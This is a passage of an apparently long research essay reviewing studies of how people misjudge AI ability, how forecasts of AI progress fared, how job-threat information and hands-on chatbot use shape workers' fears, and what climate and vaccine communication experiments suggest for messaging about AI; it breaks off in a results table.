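People can also misjudge AI without any motive to do so, by applying rules that work well for judging humans. Suppose a teacher sets a new pupil one question to find out whether the pupil is strong or weak at maths.

| Result | Chance for a strong pupil | Chance for a weak pupil | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails an easy question | 2% | 20% | Weak, by a ratio of 10 |
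| Fails a hard question | 50% | 90% | Weak, by a ratio of 1.8 |
| Solves an easy question | 98% | 80% | Strong, by a ratio of 1.2 |
| Solves a hard question | 50% | 10% | Strong, by a ratio of 5 |

Failing an easy question and solving a hard one are the most informative results about a pupil's ability, because pupils who can't do easy questions can rarely do hard ones. An AI model may find different things easy than pupils do, in which case the same reasoning leads to wrong conclusions about its ability.

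Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people apply this reasoning to ChatGPT. They gave 414 questions from a standardised maths test to both ChatGPT and human volunteers. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the humans 67 percent. The questions that humans found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest.

Other people then estimated how likely ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen human, was to solve particular questions, and earned more for accurate estimates. The 911 people who judged ChatGPT put its success rate at 80 percent on average, which was correct. But they expected it to do better on questions that were easy for humans and worse on hard ones, so their estimates explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its performance across questions. The estimates of people judging humans explained 39 percent of the variation in human performance.

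Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people one of the agent's answers and asked them to estimate again. Whether they were judging ChatGPT or a human, people lost more confidence after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and gained more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one.

Dolores, the insurance clerk, may have made this mistake when she concluded from an AI's invented billing code that the whole field was overhyped. A human colleague who invented a code would probably be bad at the rest of the job too. The same habit can make people overrate AI. Someone who sees a model solve a problem that defeats most humans may trust it with a simple chore that it gets wrong. In Dreyfuss and Raux's economic model, companies make both errors, adopting AI too late and then using it for too many tasks. The habit therefore helps explain why people misjudge what AI is good at, but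 not why they would underrate it overall.

It is reasonable to judge an unfamiliar system by the standards that work for people, and Dreyfuss and Raux leave open that AI ability may sometimes be related to what humans find difficult. Their figures are for an old version of ChatGPT. By September 2026, AI models had scored 94 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths problems, so they would probably make too few mistakes on a school test to show the pattern.

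### Forecasts scored against what happened

Experiments can show that people misjudge AI, and past forecasts can show whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate it in practice. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Many of these came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

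| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
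| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on both tests than most forecasters did, so the typical forecast was even further off than Todd's. Todd argued in early 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030 and so has reason to welcome the finding that others were too cautious, but the numbers are easy to check.

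Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very rapid development, though they later revised this to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

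Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for most of these errors. Epoch AI, a research group, scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People with those fears had reason to hope for slow progress, so wishful thinking should have made them underestimate AI's abilities. Yet they were close on most tests of AI ability, including FrontierMath, where they predicted 40 percent and the result was 40.7. They were much further off on revenue, which was not what they feared. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

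Exponential growth bias explains some of the errors. Todd admits overlooking that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. The error on revenue was different. Many of Epoch AI's forecasters expected revenue to grow exponentially, doubling or tripling each year, but they started from an outdated figure and underestimated the rate, which was about 4.8 times.

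Lack of information therefore looks like the main cause among people who follow AI closely. Todd similarly couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Lack of information could also explain why AI experts beat superforecasters on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

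The public had less information and probably less practice with growth rates, and the scores don't show which of these caused its errors. They can't rule out motive either, since they don't show which outcomes people were hoping for. Company leaders had the clearest financial reason to be optimistic, and their forecasts were too optimistic, but they were still more accurate than those of people with much less to gain. The leaders had also seen models that nobody else had.

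## Experiments on job threat and hands-on use

Researchers have tested what makes workers afraid of losing their jobs to AI by choosing at random who reads that AI threatens jobs, who watches AI do their work, and who uses it themselves.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when they think AI will replace workers soon. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their experiment on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast was for 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

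Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about unemployment caused by technology. They had little effect on when people expected AI to take over their own job or other people's, or on their support for retraining or a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than the others. Economic self-interest should have produced the opposite result, since a 40-year-old respondent would be 76 by 2060 and probably retired. But each group had only about 600 people, and those who read about an early date were not significantly more or less alarmed than those who read about a late one, so the date may not matter much.

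Other forecasts have changed beliefs, but only a little. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, found that people in the United States and Japan revised their beliefs after seeing figures on how many jobs generative AI would replace. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, people in Japan whose estimate for the following year was one percentage point below the experts' forecast raised it by about 0.03 points. At that rate, someone who started 20 points below the forecast would raise their estimate by 0.6 points. Distrust of forecasters could explain such small revisions as easily as a wish not to know.

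Reassuring evidence can also change beliefs. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 working-age people in the United States and Germany in early 2019. Some read about a study in which robots had not reduced overall employment. This lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, so roughly 56 percent of those who read it were less concerned than the average person who hadn't, compared with 50 percent if it had made no difference. The effect was still present in a follow-up survey.

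Most of the people who became less concerned about unemployment had been pessimistic about technology. They may have been learning from evidence against their own view, but the news was also pleasant, so wishful thinking could also explain the change. Pessimists didn't change their minds about policy, while optimists became less supportive of government intervention.

Arntz and colleagues also compared people who had read nothing about the effects of technology. The kind of job people had was strongly related to fear for their own employment, but not to fear of unemployment in general. Political views were related to both kinds of fear in the United States and to neither in Germany. This suggests that people's economic stake mainly affects how threatened they feel personally, while politics can also affect what they expect for everyone else.

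### News about a person's own occupation

Workers can accept a forecast for the economy and still assume that their own job is safe, so Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave people figures for their own occupation. They asked 4,284 Americans in the labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Some respondents then saw the average answer from people in their occupation in a 2020 survey. A figure of 40 percent would be bad news for a worker who had answered 10 percent but good news for one who had answered 70 percent.

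Bad news made people want more protection. Respondents who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 points higher and a basic income more than twice as large. Workers who received bad news were also more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. Good news had weaker effects. People evidently don't just ignore unwelcome information about their jobs. It is hard to tell how far they believed the figures, though, because most of the results concern what they wanted rather than what they expected.

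The experiment also shows that a simple survey comparison can mislead. Among people who saw no figure, those with no fear of automation favoured an average tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing their job favoured about 33 percent. The gap was at least 18 points, compared with 4 points in the experiment. The experimental gap may be smaller partly because some respondents didn't believe the figure they saw. But people who fear automation probably also differ from others in income, politics or confidence, in ways that would affect their views on tax whatever they thought about robots.

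Golin and Rauh told some respondents that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and told others that it came from people in similar jobs. The source made little difference, although people responded slightly more to their peers on redistribution. If trust in the speaker were the main influence on these beliefs, the source should have mattered more.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) discusses earlier experiments by Zhang in which information about automation changed readers' beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. This was true of both general information and information specific to the reader's job.

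Massimo Anelli, Aina Gallego and colleagues showed workers a video of a large language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. About 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States took part, from 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI, according to EUI's *What if you see it?* (2025). The videos affected support for policies that would restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of political statements about AI and jobs.

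Economic self-interest could explain this difference. FBK-IRVAPP's *What if you see it?* points out that these workers are often highly educated and have a strong incentive to protect their investment in specialised skills. Restrictions on AI would preserve the value of those skills. Redistribution would at best compensate workers for that lost value, and well-paid workers might have to fund it. But a video of AI doing expert work also shows people what the technology can do, so they might want rules for reasons unrelated to their own pay.

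### Managers and the threat to their staff

Managers have a different stake in AI, because it could cut their costs, replace their staff or replace them. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, surveyed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each watched one of three videos lasting about two minutes. The first gave research findings on how AI raises productivity, the second on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The next table compares the first two groups with managers who saw the neutral video.

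| Video | Plans to adopt or promote AI | Plans to hire or keep staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI raises productivity | No clear change on average | No clear change |
| AI displaces workers | 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

The effect on plans to adopt AI is large for a two-minute video. About two thirds of the managers who learned about displacement were less keen on adopting AI than the average manager in the neutral group. The productivity video probably had little effect because over 70 percent of managers already had a positive view of AI before watching, and only 13 percent expected it mainly to displace workers.

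Managers who saw evidence that AI can replace staff planned to buy less AI and hire fewer people. A manager who cared only about costs should also hire fewer people, but buy more AI. Merritt and colleagues think the managers preferred to keep things as they were, and the larger effects among those who had been planning to hire support this. Managers may also have wanted to protect their teams or their own positions, but the experiment didn't vary whose jobs were at risk.

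The displacement video made managers see fewer benefits in AI as well as more risks. This could be motivated reasoning, since evidence that a machine can do someone's job gives little reason to think it is useless. But a manager can believe that AI works and still see little benefit to the company, because they expect the damage to morale to outweigh the savings.

### Creative skills and professional image

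Some workers respond to the threat of automation by emphasising skills they think machines lack. *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (Dolan, 2025) covers nine studies of this response by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki, with more than 2,300 participants. In a typical study, participants read that either automation or foreign workers threatened jobs, then chose which skills to mention in a job application. Those who read about automation were more likely to stress their creativity. The same threat led science and engineering students to choose training in creativity over technical training, and made graphic designers more interested in creative courses.

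Participants may have stressed their creativity as a sensible career strategy rather than to defend their self-image, since people in a pilot survey had rated creative skills as hard to automate and likely to become more important. The last two studies provide better evidence of a defence, because participants kept stressing their creativity even when they read that AI was excellent at creative work. They may have wanted to believe that their best qualities were safe, or they may have doubted the description. The studies can't separate these explanations, and most of them measured imaginary career choices.

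Participants didn't give social skills, such as teamwork, the same emphasis. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, by contrast, people who read about AI put more value on a range of human qualities, including relationships. The results may differ because job applicants have to think about what an employer will pay for.

A field experiment gives more direct evidence that workers protect their image, at least in front of an employer. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. A possible contract extension depended on feedback from an evaluator. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their work got worse. Concern for reputation therefore affected how workers used AI, though it may not have changed what they believed about its abilities.

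### Half an hour with a chatbot

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues ran the most direct test of hands-on use. They recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23 percent never used them. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers asked 504 people to use ChatGPT and the other 537 not to. The median participant took 28 minutes to complete the survey, including the tasks.

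The researchers had publicly registered their predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, but both predictions were wrong.

| Belief | Effect of using ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| Technology is likely to replace me at work within five years | No clear change |
| I am likely to lose my job to someone with better technological skills | No clear change on average |
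| AI will benefit people like me, or has more benefits than drawbacks | 5 to 8 points more agreement |
| AI seriously threatens humanity, or government should limit some uses | 7 to 10 points less agreement |

Most users rated ChatGPT as useful, so a poor impression of it doesn't explain why they weren't afraid. They seem to have thought about how it could help them rather than replace them.

The fall in perceived danger is odd, because getting help with an email provides almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity. A pleasant experience may have improved people's view of the technology as a whole. Or they may have imagined something more sinister before they tried it, although everyone in the experiment already had an account.

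Results also differed by education. Among people without a university degree, 14 percent of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't use it. Among graduates, the share was 8 percent for users and 11 percent for non-users. Whether people see a chatbot as an opportunity or a threat may depend on whether they expect to master it before others do. However, Haslberger and colleagues made many such comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance.

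ChatGPT users became more supportive of government retraining programmes, even though they felt no more threatened themselves. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI but worried about people who would lose. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they didn't ask participants why they supported the programmes.

Having AI as a boss changed opinions less than using it as a tool. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, more than 1,500 American workers applied for paid work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. An algorithm or a human manager, chosen at random, gave each worker either a popular $3 task or an unpopular $1 task. The workers answered questions about AI before the task, after it and several days later.

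Having an algorithm as a boss affected how well people worked and how long they spent, but not their support for using AI in public policy. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the good task or the bad one. People may not connect an employer's software with decisions about parole or policing. By contrast, workers whose task involved reading experts' predictions about AI changed their views, even when the predictions contradicted their earlier beliefs, and the change lasted for days.

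Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the ChatGPT experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. In November 2025, the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* reported that the team planned follow-up work and thought workers might feel more at risk as AI improved. The AEA RCT Registry's *Making Workers AI Ready* lists another trial, running until May 2027, that will test whether information and clear workplace rules increase people's use of AI and change their experience of it.

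### Why heavy users could still be more afraid

The British experiment seems to contradict the American survey by Hartley and colleagues, in which heavier AI users were more afraid of losing their jobs, but the two studies measured very different things.

| | British experiment | American survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | July 2023 | 2025 to March 2026 |
| Who decided how much people used AI | Researchers | Workers and their employers |
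| Amount of use | Three short tasks | Five hours a week for the median user |
| Kind of work | Emails, arguments and reading | Whatever people's jobs involved |
| Question about job loss | Whether it was likely within five years | Its probability within two years |

The two results can both be true because the amounts of use differ so much. In the American survey, ten extra hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher expected chance of job loss. Even if use caused all of that difference, an extra half hour a week would raise the expected chance by only 0.16 points at the same rate. The British experiment couldn't have detected such a small change. With about 500 people in each group, and roughly one in ten worried about losing out to a more skilled colleague, its margin of error was nearly 4 points. The experiment shows that a short session with a chatbot doesn't frighten most people,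 but it is weak evidence about the effect of working with one every day for a year.

The kind of task probably matters too. The British participants used ChatGPT mainly for reading and writing, and in the American survey the less fearful users were those who most often used AI for writing. Dolores, the hospital clerk, might be pleased with a chatbot that improves her emails and alarmed by software that checks billing codes without her. Handing over the best part of a job can also make the rest less rewarding. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that people found a task less meaningful and put in less effort if they thought AI had done the creative part.

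Self-selection could produce the American pattern even if using AI didn't frighten anyone. Hiring Lab reports that Japanese workers became more willing to use generative AI at work after seeing data that suggested a higher risk of replacement. Fear can therefore lead people to use AI, although American workers didn't respond the same way, and the managers who learned about displacement became less keen on AI.

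Employers also influence how much people use AI. Hartley and colleagues note that companies increasingly consider AI use in annual performance reviews, which has led to concern that workers are training their replacements. Cullen, Li and Li point out in *Labor as Capital* that companies can use records of how people work to train AI to do some of the same work, so the concern is plausible. This pressure could increase both AI use and workers' fear of it.

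Using AI may have become more frightening as models improved. Chatbots in 2023 made more mistakes and needed more supervision than later ones, so using one gave people less reason to think it could replace them. This may not be the whole explanation, because in Ford's weaker data from December 2022, people who reported frequent contact with AI already expected more impact on their own jobs.

To separate these explanations, an employer could give AI tools to randomly chosen teams for several months and regularly ask everyone how likely they think they are to lose their job. If fear rose only in the teams with the tools, using AI would be the likely cause. If average fear stayed the same as in the other teams, but the most fearful workers in the teams with the tools used them most, self-selection would be the better explanation. The employer could also vary which tasks the tools handle, to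 test whether people become afraid only when AI does the core of their job.

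## Communication experiments on climate, vaccines and other disputed risks

Researchers have tested messages about climate change and vaccines for much longer than messages about AI. In most of their experiments, they compare people who see a message with people who read something unrelated, and report the difference in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, and means that about 54 percent of those who saw the message would score above the average person who didn't.

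### More facts

Many campaigns assume that people dismiss a risk because they lack information. This assumption, which critics call the "deficit model", isn't entirely wrong. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment on 935 climate sceptics, who each read one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or one of two control articles. Reading a single climate article raised belief that climate change is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for an audience that should be hard to persuade. But an index of belief, policy support, climate-friendly action and donations rose by only 0.07. Belief makes up a quarter of that index, so the other three components can hardly have changed.

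The gains also fade. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) varied what Americans read about climate change over four rounds of surveys, the last with 2,898 participants. Articles about the science made people's beliefs more accurate, but Porter told GW Today (*Study*) that the gains were "fleeting" and that articles casting doubt on the science almost eliminated them.

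### Expert consensus

Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so telling them what scientists think might work better than explaining the evidence. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how this works. According to the model, learning that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate strengthens people's own belief in climate change and their worry about it, which makes them more supportive of action.

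In the 2015 experiment, about one in eleven of the 1,104 participants read news about Angelina Jolie and a Star Wars cartoon instead of a consensus message. Kahan objected in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* that the analysis tested the message's effect only on the first step, people's estimates of scientific agreement, and that the later steps were correlations. People who think scientists agree tend to worry more, but this could be because liberals are more likely to do both. Kahan therefore compared the two groups' answers to every question.

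| Answer on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference made by the consensus message |
| --- | --- |
| Share of climate scientists who think humans are changing the climate | 12.8 points |
| Climate change is happening | 1.3 points |
| Worry about climate change | 2.5 points |
| Humans are the cause, assuming it is happening | 2.6 points |
| People should do more about it | 2.5 points |

Only the first difference was larger than chance would explain. The median belief that climate change is happening rose from 81 to 86 among people who saw the message, and also among those who read about Star Wars.

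Kahan showed that this experiment didn't establish the later steps, but not that they are false. With only about 100 people in the control group, the margin of error for support for action was about 4.5 points. The model also predicts only a small effect on support. For example, if each extra point of perceived agreement added 0.2 points of worry, and each point of worry added 0.5 points of support, the message's 12.8-point increase in perceived agreement would raise support by 12.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3 points, too little for the experiment to detect. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message changed key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, and they reported a large replication.

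A later experiment on 10,527 people gives both sides some support. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that the consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10, belief that climate change is real by 0.06 and worry by about 0.05. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Adding that 88 percent of experts consider climate change a crisis did not make the message more effective.

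The participants were volunteers, and over two thirds of them had degrees. On average they already thought 85 percent of scientists agreed, so their estimates could not rise much. People on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists changed their estimates slightly more than others, because they started further from 97 percent. If identity-protective cognition were strong here, these groups should have changed their estimates least.

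Participants in all these experiments may just be repeating the number they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tests this by treating every answer at or near 97 percent as repetition, and still finds an effect on perceived agreement. People who answered exactly 97 percent also changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave other numbers, the opposite of what repetition would produce.

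But the effect may not last. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, Deryugina and Shurchkov found that information about the consensus changed beliefs in the short run, but not support for policy or donations. According to Kahan's summary, the belief that humans are responsible had returned to about its original level six months later.

Opposing messages can remove the effect much faster. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, an experiment on 2,167 people, a consensus message raised perceived agreement by about 20 points, and a text disputing the consensus cancelled the gain. Warning people in advance that campaigners spread such claims for political reasons, a technique called inoculation, preserved part of the gain. Inoculation also wears off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance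 against misinformation* (2025) reports that written and video warnings can work for about a month, and that reminders make them last longer.

### Corrections and the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) led many journalists to believe, for several years, that correcting people's mistakes made them more stubborn. In the study, students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions also contained a correction. Conservatives who read the correction that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had possessed them. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect" and suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome news can end up with more reasons for their belief than they started with.

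Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found no backfire effect on any of them. Corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives, according to the paper's figures as quoted in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). An earlier draft, which Poynter (2016) covered, found backfire on one of 36 issues, Iraq's weapons, but that result depended on the wording of the question.

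In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) accepts that backfire effects are extremely rare. The original effect appeared in only two of five experiments, all on undergraduates at one university. Nyhan now thinks false beliefs survive because the effects of corrections fade, politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the false claims, and corrections rarely reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but that share had fallen back by 2012. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

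People can also accept a correction without changing their politics. Nyhan cites studies in which partisans updated their factual beliefs but then blamed the other side for the facts, or decided the source wasn't credible. This is a subtler form of motivated reasoning than denial, and a survey with only factual questions would not detect it.

### Fear appeals

Campaigns against smoking and dangerous driving often try to frighten people into changing their behaviour. According to the theory set out in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something about it. If they think they can't, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

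A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers with over 27,000 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the figure does not separate what people do from what they say they will do. The appeals worked better when they included advice on what to do, and better for one-off actions, such as having a medical test, than for habits. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics such as Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals succeed only in rare cases and otherwise make people defensive.

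Studies that measure fear and action separately give the critics some support. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. Threatening messages frightened people (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on laboratory measures of driving. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version made no difference.

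### Messengers with shared values

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition suggests that a message will fail if it seems to come from the other side, however good its evidence. In 2010 Kahan and colleagues tested this on about 1,500 Americans, using a proposal to vaccinate schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Participants read arguments for and against the proposal from fictional experts, whose photographs and book titles were chosen to suggest their values. Egalitarian and hierarchical participants moved further apart when an egalitarian-looking expert defended the vaccine and a traditional-looking one attacked it, but closer together when the experts swapped arguments.

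This is good evidence that the messenger matters, but not that people were protecting their identity, since it can be reasonable to trust an expert who seems to share one's priorities. Matched messengers also do not make people's beliefs more accurate, because in this experiment they could just as easily persuade people that the vaccine was dangerous.

A field study by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) suggests that the approach can work outside a survey. They ran online advertisements for a month in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers whom conservatives might identify with, and Republicans' acceptance of climate change rose by several percentage points. The advertisements also contained information, so the increase may not be due entirely to the speakers.

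### Remedies the audience can accept

People may deny a problem because they dislike the usual solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In one experiment, participants read a forecast of rising temperatures and a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation. Democrats' answers hardly changed. Another experiment found a similar effect among supporters of gun control, who played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

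The 33-point difference is far larger than most effects in this field, and it is probably an overestimate because the samples were small. Readers may also have used the remedy to judge the source. A Republican who sees a scientific forecast next to a call for regulation might trust the forecast less because they suspect an activist wrote it.

Kahan and colleagues ran a larger test in 2015, with about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Before judging a study of climate change, some participants read that scientists wanted tighter limits on emissions. Others read that scientists wanted research on geoengineering, the use of technology to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. People with opposing values disagreed less about the study's validity if they had read about geoengineering. Those who read about geoengineering also became slightly more worried about climate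 change overall, although critics had feared that a technological fix would make people complacent.

### Party leaders

Party leaders can change opinions quickly. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same subjects, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him in either direction. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* notes that Barber and Pope also found a less clear effect of Obama on Democrats.

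People followed Trump even towards liberal policies, so they weren't following him only because he shared their principles. They may still have acted out of trust rather than loyalty, since people with little time for politics may assume that a leader they like has thought about the question. Pure loyalty shouldn't depend on how a party reached its view, but Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found in three survey experiments that people followed their party significantly less when they learned that lobbyists and donors had shaped its position.

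All these experiments concern policies, so they don't show how much a leader can change what people believe about a danger. But Nyhan thinks that persuading leaders not to spread false claims, or tie them to group identities, would do more good than correcting the public afterwards.

### Long conversations

Most of the messages described so far take a few minutes to read. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a slower method, in which campaigners ask voters about their experiences without judging them and share their own. In 2016 they reported that conversations of about ten minutes with voters in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

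Their next experiments, published in 2020, covered 6,869 voters in seven places and also dealt with unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that used only arguments had no effect. Adding the non-judgemental exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. That is about as small as the effect of a consensus message on belief in climate change, but it lasted at least four months. Each conversation also cost far more to deliver than a consensus message. These experiments dealt with prejudice, which may respond to personal stories more than beliefs about a technical risk do.

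### Eleven approaches in 63 countries

These approaches are hard to compare when each team uses different people and questions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, gave 59,440 people in 63 countries either one of 11 short interventions or, as a control, a passage from Dickens. They then measured four outcomes, the last of which was how many pages of a dull number-searching task participants chose to complete, up to eight, when each page paid for planting a tree.

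| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Difference from the Dickens group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3 points on a 100-point scale |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points on a 100-point scale |
| Willingness to share information online | Gloomy messages about the consequences | 12.1 percent more |
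| Trees planted | None | No improvement, and fewer trees with several interventions |

Gloomy messages increased information sharing the most, but they reduced tree planting. They also seemed to reduce policy support among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. That is a kind of backfire, although it affected what people wanted rather than what they believed to be true, and the researchers had to estimate participants' prior beliefs. Campaigners who judged success by shares would therefore choose a message that might put off the people they most needed to persuade.

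The interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five interventions, including a consensus message, increased planting. But this analysis was exploratory, and most campaigns also have audiences with limited time.

Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. Several interventions still strengthened belief among people who started below 35, but only the letter clearly increased their support for policy. The results for action are more encouraging in a newer comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025). Some strategies worked better than others, but telling people their carbon footprint, which environmental agencies often recommend,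 didn't change their behaviour.

### Predictions for messages about AI

Five patterns have appeared often enough to be worth testing on AI:

- A message about what experts think will change people's estimates of expert opinion several times as much as their own danger belief, and will change support for regulation least. Experts disagree about AI far more than about climate change, so the effect on danger belief may be even smaller. If support for regulation moved as much as the estimates did, the prediction would be wrong.
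- Democrats and Republicans who read the same facts will usually move in the same direction. Repeated backfire in large samples would refute this.
- Most of the effect of a single message will disappear within months, and sooner if people hear the opposing case.
- Frightening warnings will increase worry and sharing more reliably than they change what people do. They should work best when people can take a specific step that seems likely to help.
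- Loyal partisans will follow their leader's position on AI policy in either direction, but less readily if they think AI companies paid for it.

There is less evidence on messengers and remedies. If it applies to AI, individualists should take a warning more seriously from a business owner than from a campaigner against big companies, and when the proposed remedy is better security technology rather than a ban. Researchers would have to vary the speaker and the remedy separately to find out which mattered.

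## Communication experiments on AI

Battiston and colleagues ran the largest experiment relevant to the predictions from climate and vaccine research. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 of them read no message. The others each read one of three statements by an invented politician and couldn't continue until they answered questions about it correctly.

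- Optimistic: automation and AI will raise productivity and create jobs, so the government should promote them.
- Pessimistic: they will worsen working conditions and destroy jobs, so the government should protect workers.
- Balanced: the future is uncertain, so the government should do both.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and people who read no statement.

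| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians should intervene (64% with no statement) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
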